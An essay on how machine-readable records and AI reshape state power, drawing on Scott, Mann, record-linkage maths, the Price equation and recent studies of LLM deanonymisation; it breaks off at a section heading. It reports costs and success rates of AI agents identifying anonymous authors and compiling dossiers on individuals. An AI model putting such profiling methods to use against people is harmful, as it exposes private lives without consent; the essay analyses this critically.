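# Machine-readable citizens and the unplanned reshaping of state power

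## What does it mean for a citizen to be machine-readable?

Governments count people in censuses, register their land, and standardize their names and addresses so that different offices can be sure they are dealing with the same person. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called this making a society legible. Legibility is how far an institution can observe, record and act on people and property. For most of history, a person had to read the records. A machine-readable citizen is someone whose identity, circumstances and conduct exist in a form that software can search, link and act on without a human reader. It is an open question whether this change could shift power from citizens to institutions without anyone intending it, and answering it starts with what the records contain.

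### One labourer, two sets of records

Cruzy is a wine village in Languedoc, in the south of France. In 1836, when it had 1,100 inhabitants in 285 households, French communes, the smallest units of local government, began listing their residents by name every five years. *Getting to Know Peasants*, by the historian Harvey Smith, reconstructs how Cruzy's list came about. The example used here adds an invented man, Antoine, to that list, but the paperwork around him is real. He is a day labourer who works on other people's estates and has cleared a small plot of his own on the hillside.

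The handwriting suggests that the village schoolmaster, who was also the municipal clerk, compiled the list. His form had thirteen columns and room for thirty names a page. He filled in each person's name, age, civil status and occupation. The form had no column for a person's place in the household, so he wrote that under "Comments". One copy stayed in the village. The other went to the prefect, the government's chief official in the department, whose staff added Antoine and everyone else on the list to the departmental totals.

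The clerk hardly needed to ask a villager anything, because the landowners who ran Cruzy knew the village families well, including "not a few of their secrets", as Smith puts it. They employed most of the labourers and lived in large houses along one boulevard. They also kept the registers of births, marriages and deaths, a list of poor families on public assistance, a polling list and a school roll. The people who kept these lists connected them, if at all, in their heads. More than a century later, Smith had to build linked files himself to follow villagers from one census to the next.

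Antoine's land tax reached him by a similar route. Each year the law fixed a sum for every department, councils divided it among districts and then communes, and local assessors split the commune's share among its taxpayers. Paris could tax Antoine without knowing he existed, but it could not tell whether he paid a fair share. *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Degrave, 2024) cites a progress report of 1817 in which the average rate was 16.6% in one department and 10% in its neighbour, while individual taxpayers within a department might pay 2.4% or 50%. If a man was late, the authorities could lodge soldiers with him until he paid.

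We can place the same man, with the same plot and bad back, in a present-day state that has linked its records. (This half is imaginary too, and the state is a composite rather than any one country.) His employer reports his wages to the tax office every month. A population register holds his address, his clinic files the back injury under the same personal number, and a benefits agency holds his claim for income support. One night a program compares the wages with the claim, finds that he earned too much in September, and lowers his October payment. No official has read anything about Antoine. A Cruzy landowner would have known that September is the harvest and that harvest wages have to last into the winter, but the database has no field for that. Antoine has still gained something, because his employer is no longer also the mayor and the keeper of the poor list.

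### Simplification and what it drops

Scott starts from the fact that officials and villagers needed to know different things. Until the nineteenth century, officials mostly wanted taxes, conscripts and order, while villagers wanted to know whether a farm would feed a family. In Ireland, villagers spoke of a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows", which helped people who lived on milk and potatoes, but a ministry couldn't use it to compare counties. The *pinte*, a French measure of volume, held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil, so no one in the capital could add up figures given in *pintes*.

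Standard measures solved the ministry's problem, and many peasants wanted them too. Whoever controlled the local measuring basket could abuse it. A lord who could not raise the number of bushels due as customary rent could insist on heaped bushels instead of level ones and collect as much as 25% more. Some of the demand for legibility came from French commoners, who consistently asked for equal measures in their petitions before the Revolution of 1789. The clergy and nobility did not mention the subject in theirs.

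Surnames show the administrative motive more clearly. In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, decreed that Filipinos take permanent Hispanic surnames from a printed catalogue. Officials gave each town a few pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. Clavería wanted every local official to keep an eight-column table that included tribute, communal labour, age, marital status and exemptions. He estimated that the scheme would cost up to 20,000 pesos and bring in 100,000 or 200,000 a year. To enforce the new names, he barred priests and officials from accepting any document that used another one. But the plan also backfired, because clerks rarely recorded people's earlier names and so lost track of who had owned and paid what.

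The equivalent tool for land was the cadastre, an official register of land parcels with their location, size, value and owner. A guide from the Archives du Pas-de-Calais, a departmental archive in northern France, describes the French procedure. Surveyors divided a commune into lettered sections, drew and numbered each parcel that had a single owner and a single use, and sorted the parcels into classes by soil and use. A parcel's class determined its estimated net income, which determined the tax. The procedure assumes that each piece of land has one owner. Scott contrasts this with a composite village based on his knowledge of Southeast Asia, where families redistribute the fields every seven years, fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up, and when a tree comes down its owner keeps the trunk, the neighbours take the branches and a poor household takes the leaves. A cadastral map cannot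 record these customs, and a court that accepts only the map as evidence will eventually abolish them.

Censuses did something similar when they recorded people's work. Smith quotes a historian who complained that in nineteenth-century French lists, the word *cultivateur* could mean a farmer with 50 hectares or a humble day labourer. Some clerks in the north used compounds such as *cultivateur-locataire-journalier*, roughly "farmer-tenant-labourer", because the rural poor made their living from several occupations, which changed with the season and with age. Antoine worked for wages and also owned a plot, but he had only one line in the occupation column.

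Scott describes how officials create an official fact in three steps. They agree on a unit or category, assign each person or parcel to it, and add up the results. The second step discards detail, which Scott accepts because an official who tried to record everything could administer nothing. He objects to what happens when the category is backed by force. Until 1917, for example, France taxed houses by their doors and windows as an easy way to estimate size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which harmed their health for more than a century.

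Scott warns against nostalgia for local knowledge, because customary arrangements were usually unequal and the people who held the knowledge often used it to dominate others. A reply to Scott in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2010) gives an example from the sixth-century Roman Empire. The emperor Justinian worried about soldiers who had become landlords' private enforcers. Flavius Apion, a landlord whose men beat his tenants, also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. Tenants whom the emperor could not see were still not free, because Apion could see them.

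Scott describes official facts as typically static and aggregate, but linked digital records can follow one person and change whenever that person's wages do. Clavería had a similar aim with his ninth column, for changes of status, which he wanted inspected monthly. AI extends this to letters and images that never fitted a column. But someone still chooses the categories, and they can still be wrong. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew survey of Facebook users about the interest categories that the company had assigned to them for advertising. Only 13% found the categories very accurate, 27% felt misrepresented, and 11% had no categories at all. That was a commercial system in 2019, and its error rate is no guide to a tax office's today. The survey does show that machine-readable people can be read incorrectly, and a wrong entry can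 trigger a decision as readily as a right one.

### Capacity and power

Social scientists have split the idea of a strong state into parts. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation* (2023), define two of them. Information capacity is a state's ability to gather and process reliable information about its people and territory. Fiscal capacity is its ability to raise revenue, above all through taxes. To measure information capacity, vom Hau and colleagues use a proxy from earlier work, the degree to which ages reported in a census bunch at numbers ending in 0 and 5. Ages bunch this way where people do not know their birth dates or census-takers cannot do their job properly, so a smoother curve of ages indicates better information. Historians and economists disagree about whether better information produced richer or stronger states.

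*The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), divides state power differently, into despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann's example of pure despotic power is an imaginary ruler, the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded, but only if they are within reach. Many historical emperors had the same power and the same limit. The leaders of a modern democracy, by contrast, cannot execute a critic, but their tax office can assess nearly everyone's income at source. Mann combines the two dimensions to define four types of state.

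| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend. Legibility belongs with infrastructural power. Mann wrote in 1984 that the state could instantly recall "a massive amount of information about all of us". The worry about machine-readable citizens is that gains in infrastructural power might increase despotic power too, moving a country from the top right of the table to the bottom right. Mann treats the two as separate dimensions, so his scheme doesn't make this move inevitable. But he allows that the more binding rules a state can enforce, the more likely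 it is to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even where it stays weak against the powerful.

An official who can tell people apart can treat them differently, for better or worse. Scott's example of a benefit is the Center for Disease Control in Atlanta, whose network of sample hospitals allowed it to first identify AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. His example of harm is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office produced in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, on which each dot stands for ten Jews. The office drew on the city's population and business registers and on an order that made Jews register themselves. The map and lists of residents guided the round-up, and the authorities eventually deported 65,000 people. Scott comments that the same capacity could in principle have been used to feed them. That is a fair comment about the population register but a less convincing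 one about the map, since somebody had to decide to plot where Jews lived.

A state's ignorance of its citizens can also harm them. When officials cannot tell who is able to pay taxes, they resort to measures like lodging soldiers in a late payer's house. During the First World War, the Russian government requisitioned grain and animals without knowing what farmers had, which ruined some while others hoarded. So a less legible population is not necessarily treated better. Nor does Scott think that legibility alone leads to disaster. In his account, the great planning disasters of the twentieth century also required rulers with a utopian scheme, an authoritarian state to impose it, and a society too weak to resist.

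There may also be a point past which making citizens more visible weakens the state. In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati argue that people who expect to be monitored censor themselves and withdraw from public life, and that the state then loses the trust that voluntary compliance depends on. If they are right, even a government interested only in its own effectiveness would have a reason to stop at that point, though it would first have to recognize it.

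### Who "the state" is

Alston and Carugati warn against taking literally the idea that a government has a single set of interests, which the last few paragraphs used as shorthand. A modern state consists of legislators, courts, agencies, investigators, prosecutors and administrators whose aims differ and sometimes conflict, and its actions result from their interaction.

The French cadastre, or land register, is a good example. Napoleon's finance ministry began it in 1807 to make the land tax fairer, with state-appointed experts valuing every plot. After his fall, a royalist majority disliked the project, and a law of 1821 made it optional, moved the funding to the departments and left the valuations to local landowners. Surveyors had covered every commune by about 1846. Degrave shows that the people who finished the cadastre had different aims from those who started it.

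The shorthand is less misleading where all significant power runs through one chain of command, as in Mann's authoritarian type. There it may be reasonable to ask what the leadership wants and to expect the records to serve those aims. In a democracy, the question "why did the state do this?" often has no single answer, and the two main accounts of what machine-readable records might do to citizens differ on how much that matters.

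### Two accounts

According to the account of emergent disempowerment, people lose influence over institutions through many separate decisions, none of them intended to have that effect. Agencies adopt better records to save money or catch errors, and institutions gradually depend less on the cooperation of the people they govern.

On the deliberate capture account, identifiable people intentionally use state or AI capabilities to take or entrench power. Linked records matter because they help such people do this more effectively, so the main concern is who controls the records.

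The first account allows for deliberate decisions. In the case of the present-day Antoine, a legislature decided that employers should report wages monthly, to reduce tax evasion. A health ministry decided to use the population register so that screening invitations would reach the right address. The benefits agency decided to check claims against wages after auditors criticised its overpayments. A court might then have decided, in one serious criminal case, that the police could consult all of these records. Somebody could defend each decision in public, but nobody decided that a seasonal worker's income, health and movements should be open to inspection together. Alston and Carugati describe a balance reached in this way as an answer "to a question that was never put". The emergent account holds only if there is a separate explanation of how a series of such choices could keep moving in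 one direction without anyone steering.

"No deliberate choice to control" is therefore a claim about the decisions as a whole, so evidence about any single decision does little to settle it. If the emergent account is right, we would still expect to find minutes showing that an agency fully intended to link two databases. The lack of a master plan doesn't refute the account of capture either, because people who mean to seize power have reason not to write their plans down, and they may arrive after others have built the records for ordinary purposes.

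## What can AI read that a census or register could not?

The database that cut Antoine's October payment had no field for the harvest, but the explanation may have been on file. He might have written to the benefits agency about his September wages. A nurse might have typed "hurt his back picking grapes" into the clinic's notes, and a call centre might have kept a recording of him asking where his money had gone. Older software could store the letter, notes and recording, but could do little with them until a clerk had gone through them and filled in a form. Language models, AI systems trained on very large collections of text, can work directly from the letter or a transcript of the call.

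### From traces to decisions

To use such traces, an institution has to capture them, extract facts from them, link the facts to the right person, infer what is missing from the records, and act on the result. AI has changed some of these steps much more than others.

Data capture had already become continuous. Cruzy's clerk made his list every five years, whereas phones, payment systems and cameras produce data all day, mostly as a by-product. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move from surveys to sensors. One of its examples is the European border surveillance system, which uses drones and satellites to trace migrants' phone signals in the Mediterranean.

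Language models have made more difference to extraction. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thin descriptions, such as a wage figure, from thick ones, which keep the context that explains what the figure means. A landowner in Cruzy had a thick description of Antoine's September. Large organisations had to rely on thin descriptions because only human analysts could write or assess thick ones, and language models now do part of that work. Kommers and colleagues hope this will lead to systems that serve people better, though an investigator could use the same ability.

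AI can infer facts that nobody recorded. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The post mentions no city or age, but a language model can infer that the blogger is in Melbourne and between 45 and 50 years old.

The person on file is likely to notice only the action step, when a program stops a payment or an official opens an investigation. By then, a mistake from an earlier step looks like any other fact in the file.

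### Linking records about the same person

Where everyone has a personal number, as in Antoine's imaginary state, linking two files is mostly a matter of looking the number up. Many files share no such number, and statisticians usually link them with a model that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide from Britain's Ministry of Justice, explains it using two probabilities for each field that the records have in common:

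- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because people move house and change their names, and clerks make typing errors.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It measures coincidence, so it is high for sex and very low for date of birth.

A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person. The Australian Bureau of Statistics adds another weight for blank fields.

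Suppose the benefits agency wants to find Antoine's record in a wage file of 10,000 workers, which contains exactly one record for him. Before the agency compares any fields, the odds that a given record is his are 1 to 9,999, which gives a starting score of −13.29. The values below come from the ministry's guide, except the *m* values for surname and sex, which are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Score if it agrees | Score if it disagrees |
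|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 | −5.64 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 | −5.64 |

If all three fields agree, the total is 8.53, which means odds of about 370 to 1, or a probability of 99.7%. If a clerk has mistyped Antoine's date of birth, the total for his own record drops to −10.37 and the probability to less than 0.1%. In a file of ten million workers, the starting score would be −23.25, and agreement on all three fields would leave only a 27% chance that the record was Antoine's. An agency that wants to link a whole population therefore needs more fields, such as addresses. The model also assumes that the fields are independent, which is false for relatives. If Antoine had a twin brother in the smaller file, the brother's record would also get a probability of 99.7%.

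The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how the ministry uses its own program, Splink, to link records from courts, prisons and probation. One magistrates' court system holds 19.6 million records, and the files contain aliases, typing errors and gaps. Analysts used to wait up to a year for linked data, which the ministry now refreshes every week. Court staff use the program to find a defendant's probation records before sentencing, and a pilot in Essex uses it to check daily whether the police have arrested anyone on probation. The matching is usually automatic. People can complain through the justice system's ordinary procedures, but there is no specific procedure for challenging a link.

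None of this requires a language model. Splink can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute, according to its page for programmers, *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*. Language models matter when the records have no fields in common, as with two sets of forum posts or an interview and a professional profile.

### Categories from a form and categories from data

Surname, date of birth and sex are categories that someone chose before collecting any data. In a paper subtitled "Seeing like an artificial neural network", Törnberg and colleagues argue that statistics always works this way. A statistical office has to impose its categories on people before it can count them. Conventional software works the same way, since a programmer writes rules such as "if wages exceed this amount, reduce the payment".

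An artificial neural network, the technology behind most current AI, is a long series of calculations with adjustable weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer for many past cases and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule, and it is very hard to recover one from the finished weights. Törnberg and colleagues describe two further shifts, from variables to patterns and from rules to associations. In one of their examples, a city tried using residents' Google searches for food poisoning symptoms to decide where to send restaurant inspectors, whereas the usual approach is to set hygiene rules in advance.

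Törnberg and colleagues worry that people will find it harder to argue with categories derived from data. If a form has a box for race, citizens can object to the box or to what officials do with it. A network may instead pick up an unnamed combination of features that correlates with race. Amazon trained a recruitment system on past applications and withheld the applicants' gender, but the system detected gender from subtle cues and rejected women. They conclude that such features can't become "the subject of politics".

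That conclusion is too strong. People at Amazon did find the problem, and anyone with access to a system's results can compare how it treats men and women without understanding its weights. People also still choose what a network should predict. A system that looks for "successful applicants" or "fraudulent claims" relies on somebody's earlier judgement about who succeeded or cheated, which citizens can dispute. Some newer systems also show evidence for their predictions. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that infers traits such as age, income and occupation from people's posts and cites supporting posts for over 98% of its predictions.

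But these remedies help an auditor more than they help Antoine. He can argue that a monthly wage limit is unfair to seasonal workers, because he can read the rule. If a network flagged him because his file resembled those of people who had cheated, he would have no rule to argue against, and he couldn't see the other files.

Language models also blur the contrast. Törnberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with networks that analyse data, but an agency could ask a language model to sort a million letters by whether the writer mentions seasonal work. An official would have chosen that category as deliberately as the columns on Cruzy's census form, but nobody would have had to fill in a form.

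How quickly governments will make this shift is uncertain. Törnberg and colleagues cite a study of the Norwegian tax administration, where existing laws, organisational structures and data formats made AI hard to introduce. They expect long periods of gradual change with occasional rapid transitions, often starting in areas such as border control, where the people who bear the risks have little influence. Fourcade and Gordon argue in *Learning like a state* that what governments try to do increasingly depends on what data make possible. If so, a government's aims could change because its data had changed, and the emergent account depends on this kind of drift.

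### What models can work out about individuals

Several recent experiments test whether a model can identify who wrote an anonymous text. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, reports a test of five models on about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020 and never made public. Given a single review and no access to the web, the best model named the author 55% of the time and the weakest about 5%. The reviewers were researchers, and accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing had been in the model's training data. The result suggests that people who publish a lot are at risk of being identified, but it does not mean that a model could identify someone who has published little, such as a farm labourer, from a letter.

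In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent with web access to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed the identifying details before the test. The agent identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4. These users were easier targets than most because they had never tried to hide their identities.

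In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts. With the system set so that 90% of its guesses were right, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. They extrapolate that it would find about 27% among 100 million. As with Antoine and the wage file, a larger pool makes each match less certain. Even so, when the system was set so that 99% of its guesses were right, it found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models.

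*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows how much the choice of subjects matters. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with a known public presence and tested 15 model set-ups on them. The best set-ups identified about 48% of the people. Among answers the models marked as high-confidence, six of the 15 set-ups were right 89–97% of the time. But in a set of 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Part of the gap arises because nobody outside the project knows who the real interviewees were, so some correct guesses may have gone uncounted.

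Traits are easier to infer than names. Khan and colleagues' program was right about 87% of the time on one standard test, which covers eight attributes, and about 85% of the time on another. The first test uses comments by invented people, which may be tidier than real people's comments.

Other experiments test what AI can find out about a person from their name. Chen and colleagues recruited 30 computer scientists and gave their system only each person's name and employer. The best version collected about 96 facts per person for less than $3. Of these, 93% were correct, which left six or seven false statements in a profile with nothing to mark them as false. Human experts found only about 15 facts each but made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case for privacy, since so much about them is public.

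*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study so far. Its agent investigated about 140 consenting volunteers using only sources that anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, the agent matched professional investigators, at about $16 a person compared with nearly $300. A full dossier cost about $100. One revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought well hidden. The 89 volunteers who read and rated their own dossiers gave them an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to do the same work. Volunteers can judge accuracy, but they were guessing at the hours, so the direct comparison with investigators is better evidence about cost.

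These experiments all used online text or public sources. A government also holds tax, health and police files, which include many people who leave few traces online. The experiments probably overstate what AI could learn about an average person from the open web and understate what a government could learn from its own records.

### Why the cost of reading matters more than the amount of data

Long before language models existed, governments had more data than they could use. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), James Ball, a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks, recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) struggled to show Congress what its mass collection had achieved. After spending billions of dollars, it could point to one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. London is full of cameras, but nobody watches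 most of the recordings.

More data would not have helped an agency in that position. Analysts who can listen to a thousand calls a day can still listen to only a thousand after the archive doubles. When the cost of listening falls, the whole archive becomes usable, including material from years when people could reasonably assume nobody would look at it.

The results in Paleka and colleagues give a sense of scale. At 30 hours each, dossiers on the 100,000 residents of a small city would take three million hours, or a year's work for nearly 1,900 investigators. No police force would assign that many people, and the recruitment alone would attract attention. At $100 each, the same dossiers would cost $10 million and need hardly any investigators. Lermen and colleagues similarly note that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their system uses, so the main change is in cost.

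Courts have treated this kind of difficulty as a protection. US law calls it practical obscurity, meaning that scattered public facts are effectively private if collecting them takes enough work. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, even though the notice was public.

Limited attention also forced agencies to choose. An investigator with time for ten files needed a reason to pick those ten, and a supervisor could ask what it was. No legislature designed this safeguard, and it can disappear without a repeal. It weakens whenever reading files takes less work, even if officials follow the same rules. Its loss is therefore one of the better candidates for a change in power that nobody chose, though a government that wanted to watch its opponents would benefit just as much.

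Cheaper reading can also help the people whose files are read. The benefits agency could now afford to have every letter read, including Antoine's explanation of his harvest wages, before reducing a payment. Whether it does depends on how it spends the savings.

AI has reduced the work of checking files less than the work of reading them. At the error rate that Chen and colleagues measured, profiles for a city of 100,000 people would contain more than 600,000 false statements. Finding them would take the kind of human labour that the system was meant to save, so an agency could easily end up reading everyone's file but verifying very few.

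There is much less evidence about how agencies use these abilities than about the abilities themselves. Privacy International's November 2026 investigation, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, found that intelligence services appear to use AI to interpret bulk data, analyse sentiment and map relationships. The campaign group had to piece this together from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements.

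### What AI misses or misreads

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that these tools will produce a state that sees everything. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they describe AI as a new form of "coarse-graining", a simplified picture of something complex that keeps some features and discards the rest. Prices and census categories are older examples. The discarded details can determine who benefits. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into broad grades, and the owners of grain elevators mixed good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. The farmers who had supplied the good grain felt robbed but had trouble explaining how.

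The most predictable loss is in the handling of rare cases. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, and such models tend to do worse in unusual situations, sometimes without any sign that they are unreliable there. An official who meets a strange case may reconsider what the rule is for, while a program applies the boundary it has already learned. For example, harvest wages are normal in Cruzy but could look like an anomaly in a national file.

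This objection is strongest against systems that score a whole population with one model. It is weaker against an agent that spends $100 investigating one person, because the agent doesn't treat that person as an average. The dossiers in Paleka and colleagues' study were full of facts that applied to nobody else. AI could therefore reduce some errors about unusual people if an agency were willing to pay for individual investigations.

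Better models can't recover what nobody recorded. A man who is paid in cash and settles disputes face to face leaves few records for a model to read. Speech is a partial exception, since software can transcribe it, but researchers know less about what can be inferred from it. *SPARC* (2026), a study of authorship in transcribed speech, notes that the main datasets for inferring personal traits all consist of written social media posts. Some groups' records also have more gaps than others'. The Ministry of Justice acknowledges that its record linkage may be less accurate for groups whose records contain more typing errors or missing details, though it does not believe that Splink makes this worse than earlier methods did.

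Farrell and Shalizi cite research arguing that authoritarian governments suppress the open dissent they would need as training data to predict unrest. An AI system trained on such a country's records might classify people as content when they are afraid to complain.

False text can also mislead AI. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in their interviews with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell by half. Some models detected the contradictions but classified them as transcription errors. People who know that software will process their words also have a reason to tailor them to it. Chinese provincial officials whose careers depended on growth figures learned to manipulate those figures, and Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to do the same to AI-generated reports about their work. An AI summary of provincial harvest reports under Mao would have been as wrong as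 the reports themselves. Provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

Farrell and Shalizi therefore distrust sweeping forecasts, whether of an all-powerful dictatorship or of software that replaces the civil service. They accept that language models can combine scattered files in ways earlier bureaucracies could not, and that this could be extraordinary "for better or worse". But they think nobody knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with language models will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope.

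Their argument is more convincing about omniscience than about power. Rulers who rely on a distorted picture may lose control of their officials, as the Chinese examples suggest, but they can still use an inaccurate record to find and harm the people in it. The Amsterdam map of 1941 was a very coarse summary, yet it helped guide a round-up.

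## How can institutions change direction without anyone choosing the direction?

Somebody chose to draw the Amsterdam map, but the emergent account concerns outcomes that nobody chose, so it has to explain why many separate decisions would keep pushing in the same direction. Its main candidate explanation is selection. If the states, agencies or rules that rely most on records also tend to survive, grow or attract imitators, reliance on records will spread, even while the people involved are thinking about wars, overpayments or next year's budget.

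### What a selection explanation needs

Selection can explain a change only if units differ in some trait, the trait affects which of them survive, grow or are imitated, and the differences last from one round to the next. The last condition matters because if every agency reorganised itself from scratch each year, the success of data-heavy agencies this year would have no effect on the next. When all three conditions hold, there is a selection pressure, meaning that some units tend to do better than others because of a trait they have.

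Selection can act on states. Rulers differ in how well they can find taxable land, and a ruler who finds more of it can pay more soldiers and take territory from a neighbour. The tax office, debts and laws outlive the ruler who created them.

Agencies within a state compete for money. Suppose one branch of Antoine's benefits agency matches wages against claims while another interviews claimants. The first can send the finance ministry a figure for the overpayments it stopped. The second may prevent just as much hardship but will struggle to measure it. If the ministry funds what it can count, the first branch will grow, and its new staff and software contracts will still be there next year.

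Rules can also compete, and those that are easier to apply may spread. A rule that reduces a benefit when monthly wages exceed a set amount takes little extra work to apply to another million claims. An exception for seasonal workers whose wages have to last the winter needs a clerk to ask about their circumstances. When the agency launches a housing benefit, its programmers can reuse the code for the wage rule, but applying the exception requires a new team of clerks. The exception could become rare even if nobody dislikes seasonal workers. Language models might weaken this pressure, since they could make the exception easy to apply as well.

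### The Price equation

A short equation separates selection from other kinds of change. George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, devised it to describe natural selection. As Gardner explains in *Price's equation made clear* (2020), it applies to any two collections, living or not, as long as each member of the second traces back to a member of the first. For government agencies, the two collections can be the same agencies before and after a budget cycle:

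Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

- *z* is an agency's level of the trait. Here it is the share of decisions that the agency bases on linked data.
- z̄ is the average of *z* across all agencies, with each agency counting in proportion to its starting budget, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one cycle.
- *w* is the factor by which an agency's budget grows, and w̄ is its average, weighted in the same way.
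- Δ*z* is the change in the trait within an agency.
- E is the budget-weighted average of whatever is in the brackets.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth and trait, E(*wz*) − w̄z̄. It is positive when agencies with more of the trait tend to grow faster.

The equation follows from these definitions. An agency that starts with a share *q* of the total budget ends the cycle with a share *qw*/w̄ and a trait level of *z* + Δ*z*. Summing *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*)/w̄ over all agencies gives the new average, E(*wz*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, turns the first term into Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄.

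The first term of the equation is selection, in which money moves between agencies while each agency keeps its habits. The second term is change within agencies, which includes learning, imitation and deliberate adoption.

In an invented example, the first term raises the average by itself. A government has many agencies with equal budgets. Half of them base 20% of their decisions on linked data and the other half 80%, so the average, z̄, is 0.50. In each cycle, the first group's budgets stay flat (*w* = 1.0) and the second group's grow by 10% (*w* = 1.1), so w̄ is 1.05. E(*wz*) is half of 1.0 × 0.2 plus half of 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.54. The covariance is 0.54 − 1.05 × 0.50 = 0.015, and dividing by w̄ gives about 0.014. The second term is zero because no agency changes its reliance on linked data, so the average rises from 0.50 to about 0.514 in the first cycle.

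After twenty cycles, the data-heavy agencies' budgets are 6.7 times their original size and make up 87% of the total. The average has reached about 0.72, though every agency still works as it did at the start. If each agency's number of decisions is proportional to its budget, a citizen's chance of facing a decision based on linked data has risen from 50% to 72%.

This happened without any agency closing. But average reliance on data can never pass 0.8, because selection only shifts money among existing ways of working. The rise also slows as the other agencies shrink, and in the twentieth cycle the average rises by only about 0.007. Reliance can't reach 0.9 until somebody designs an agency that works that way, so the emergent account still depends on deliberate invention.

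### The same trend from different causes

A change in a population's average does not prove that selection is at work. Nettle (2020) shows this in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five members of the previous generation. In the first simulation, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In the second, they pick teachers at random but forget some of the details. In the third, they prefer virtuosos with complicated songs, but forget so much that the songs get simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, although selection favours simplicity only in the first.

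The invented agencies can produce the same puzzle in a single budget cycle:

| | Budget growth, low-data agencies | Budget growth, data-heavy agencies | Change within every agency | Selection term | Within-agency term | Rise in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money moves to data-heavy agencies | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | +0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Every agency uses more data | 1.05 | 1.05 | +0.014 | 0 | +0.014 | 0.014 |
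| Every agency uses more data although funding favours low-data ones | 1.1 | 1.0 | +0.028 | −0.014 | +0.028 | 0.014 |

Anyone who wants to show selection therefore needs each agency's budget and habits over time, as well as the overall trend.

Even with those figures, the equation only describes what happened. Gardner reports that some critics compare it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation defines selection precisely enough for people to measure it, but it doesn't predict the next cycle or explain why one agency's budget grew faster than another's.

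This matters for the two accounts because intent can affect either term. A minister who wants to watch the opposition might double the budget of the agency with the best files, which would raise the covariance just as an unthinking preference for countable savings would. So the selection term does not measure unintended change. The second term does not measure chance, either. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to online communities, divides change into selective forces and "stochastic", or random, ones. That label would be misleading for a government, since an agency that links its files because the cabinet ordered it to hasn't changed at random.

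Selection can also favor opposite traits at different levels. Biologists encountered this problem in explaining altruism, since an animal that makes sacrifices for its group may do worse than other members while helping the group do well. Gardner shows that the covariance splits into a part between groups and a part within them. If Alston and Carugati are right that heavy monitoring eventually weakens a state, data-heavy agencies could become more common within every state even while the states with the fewest of them did best. Competition between states might eventually correct this, but states collapse far less often than they set budgets.

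### War, trade and the survival of states

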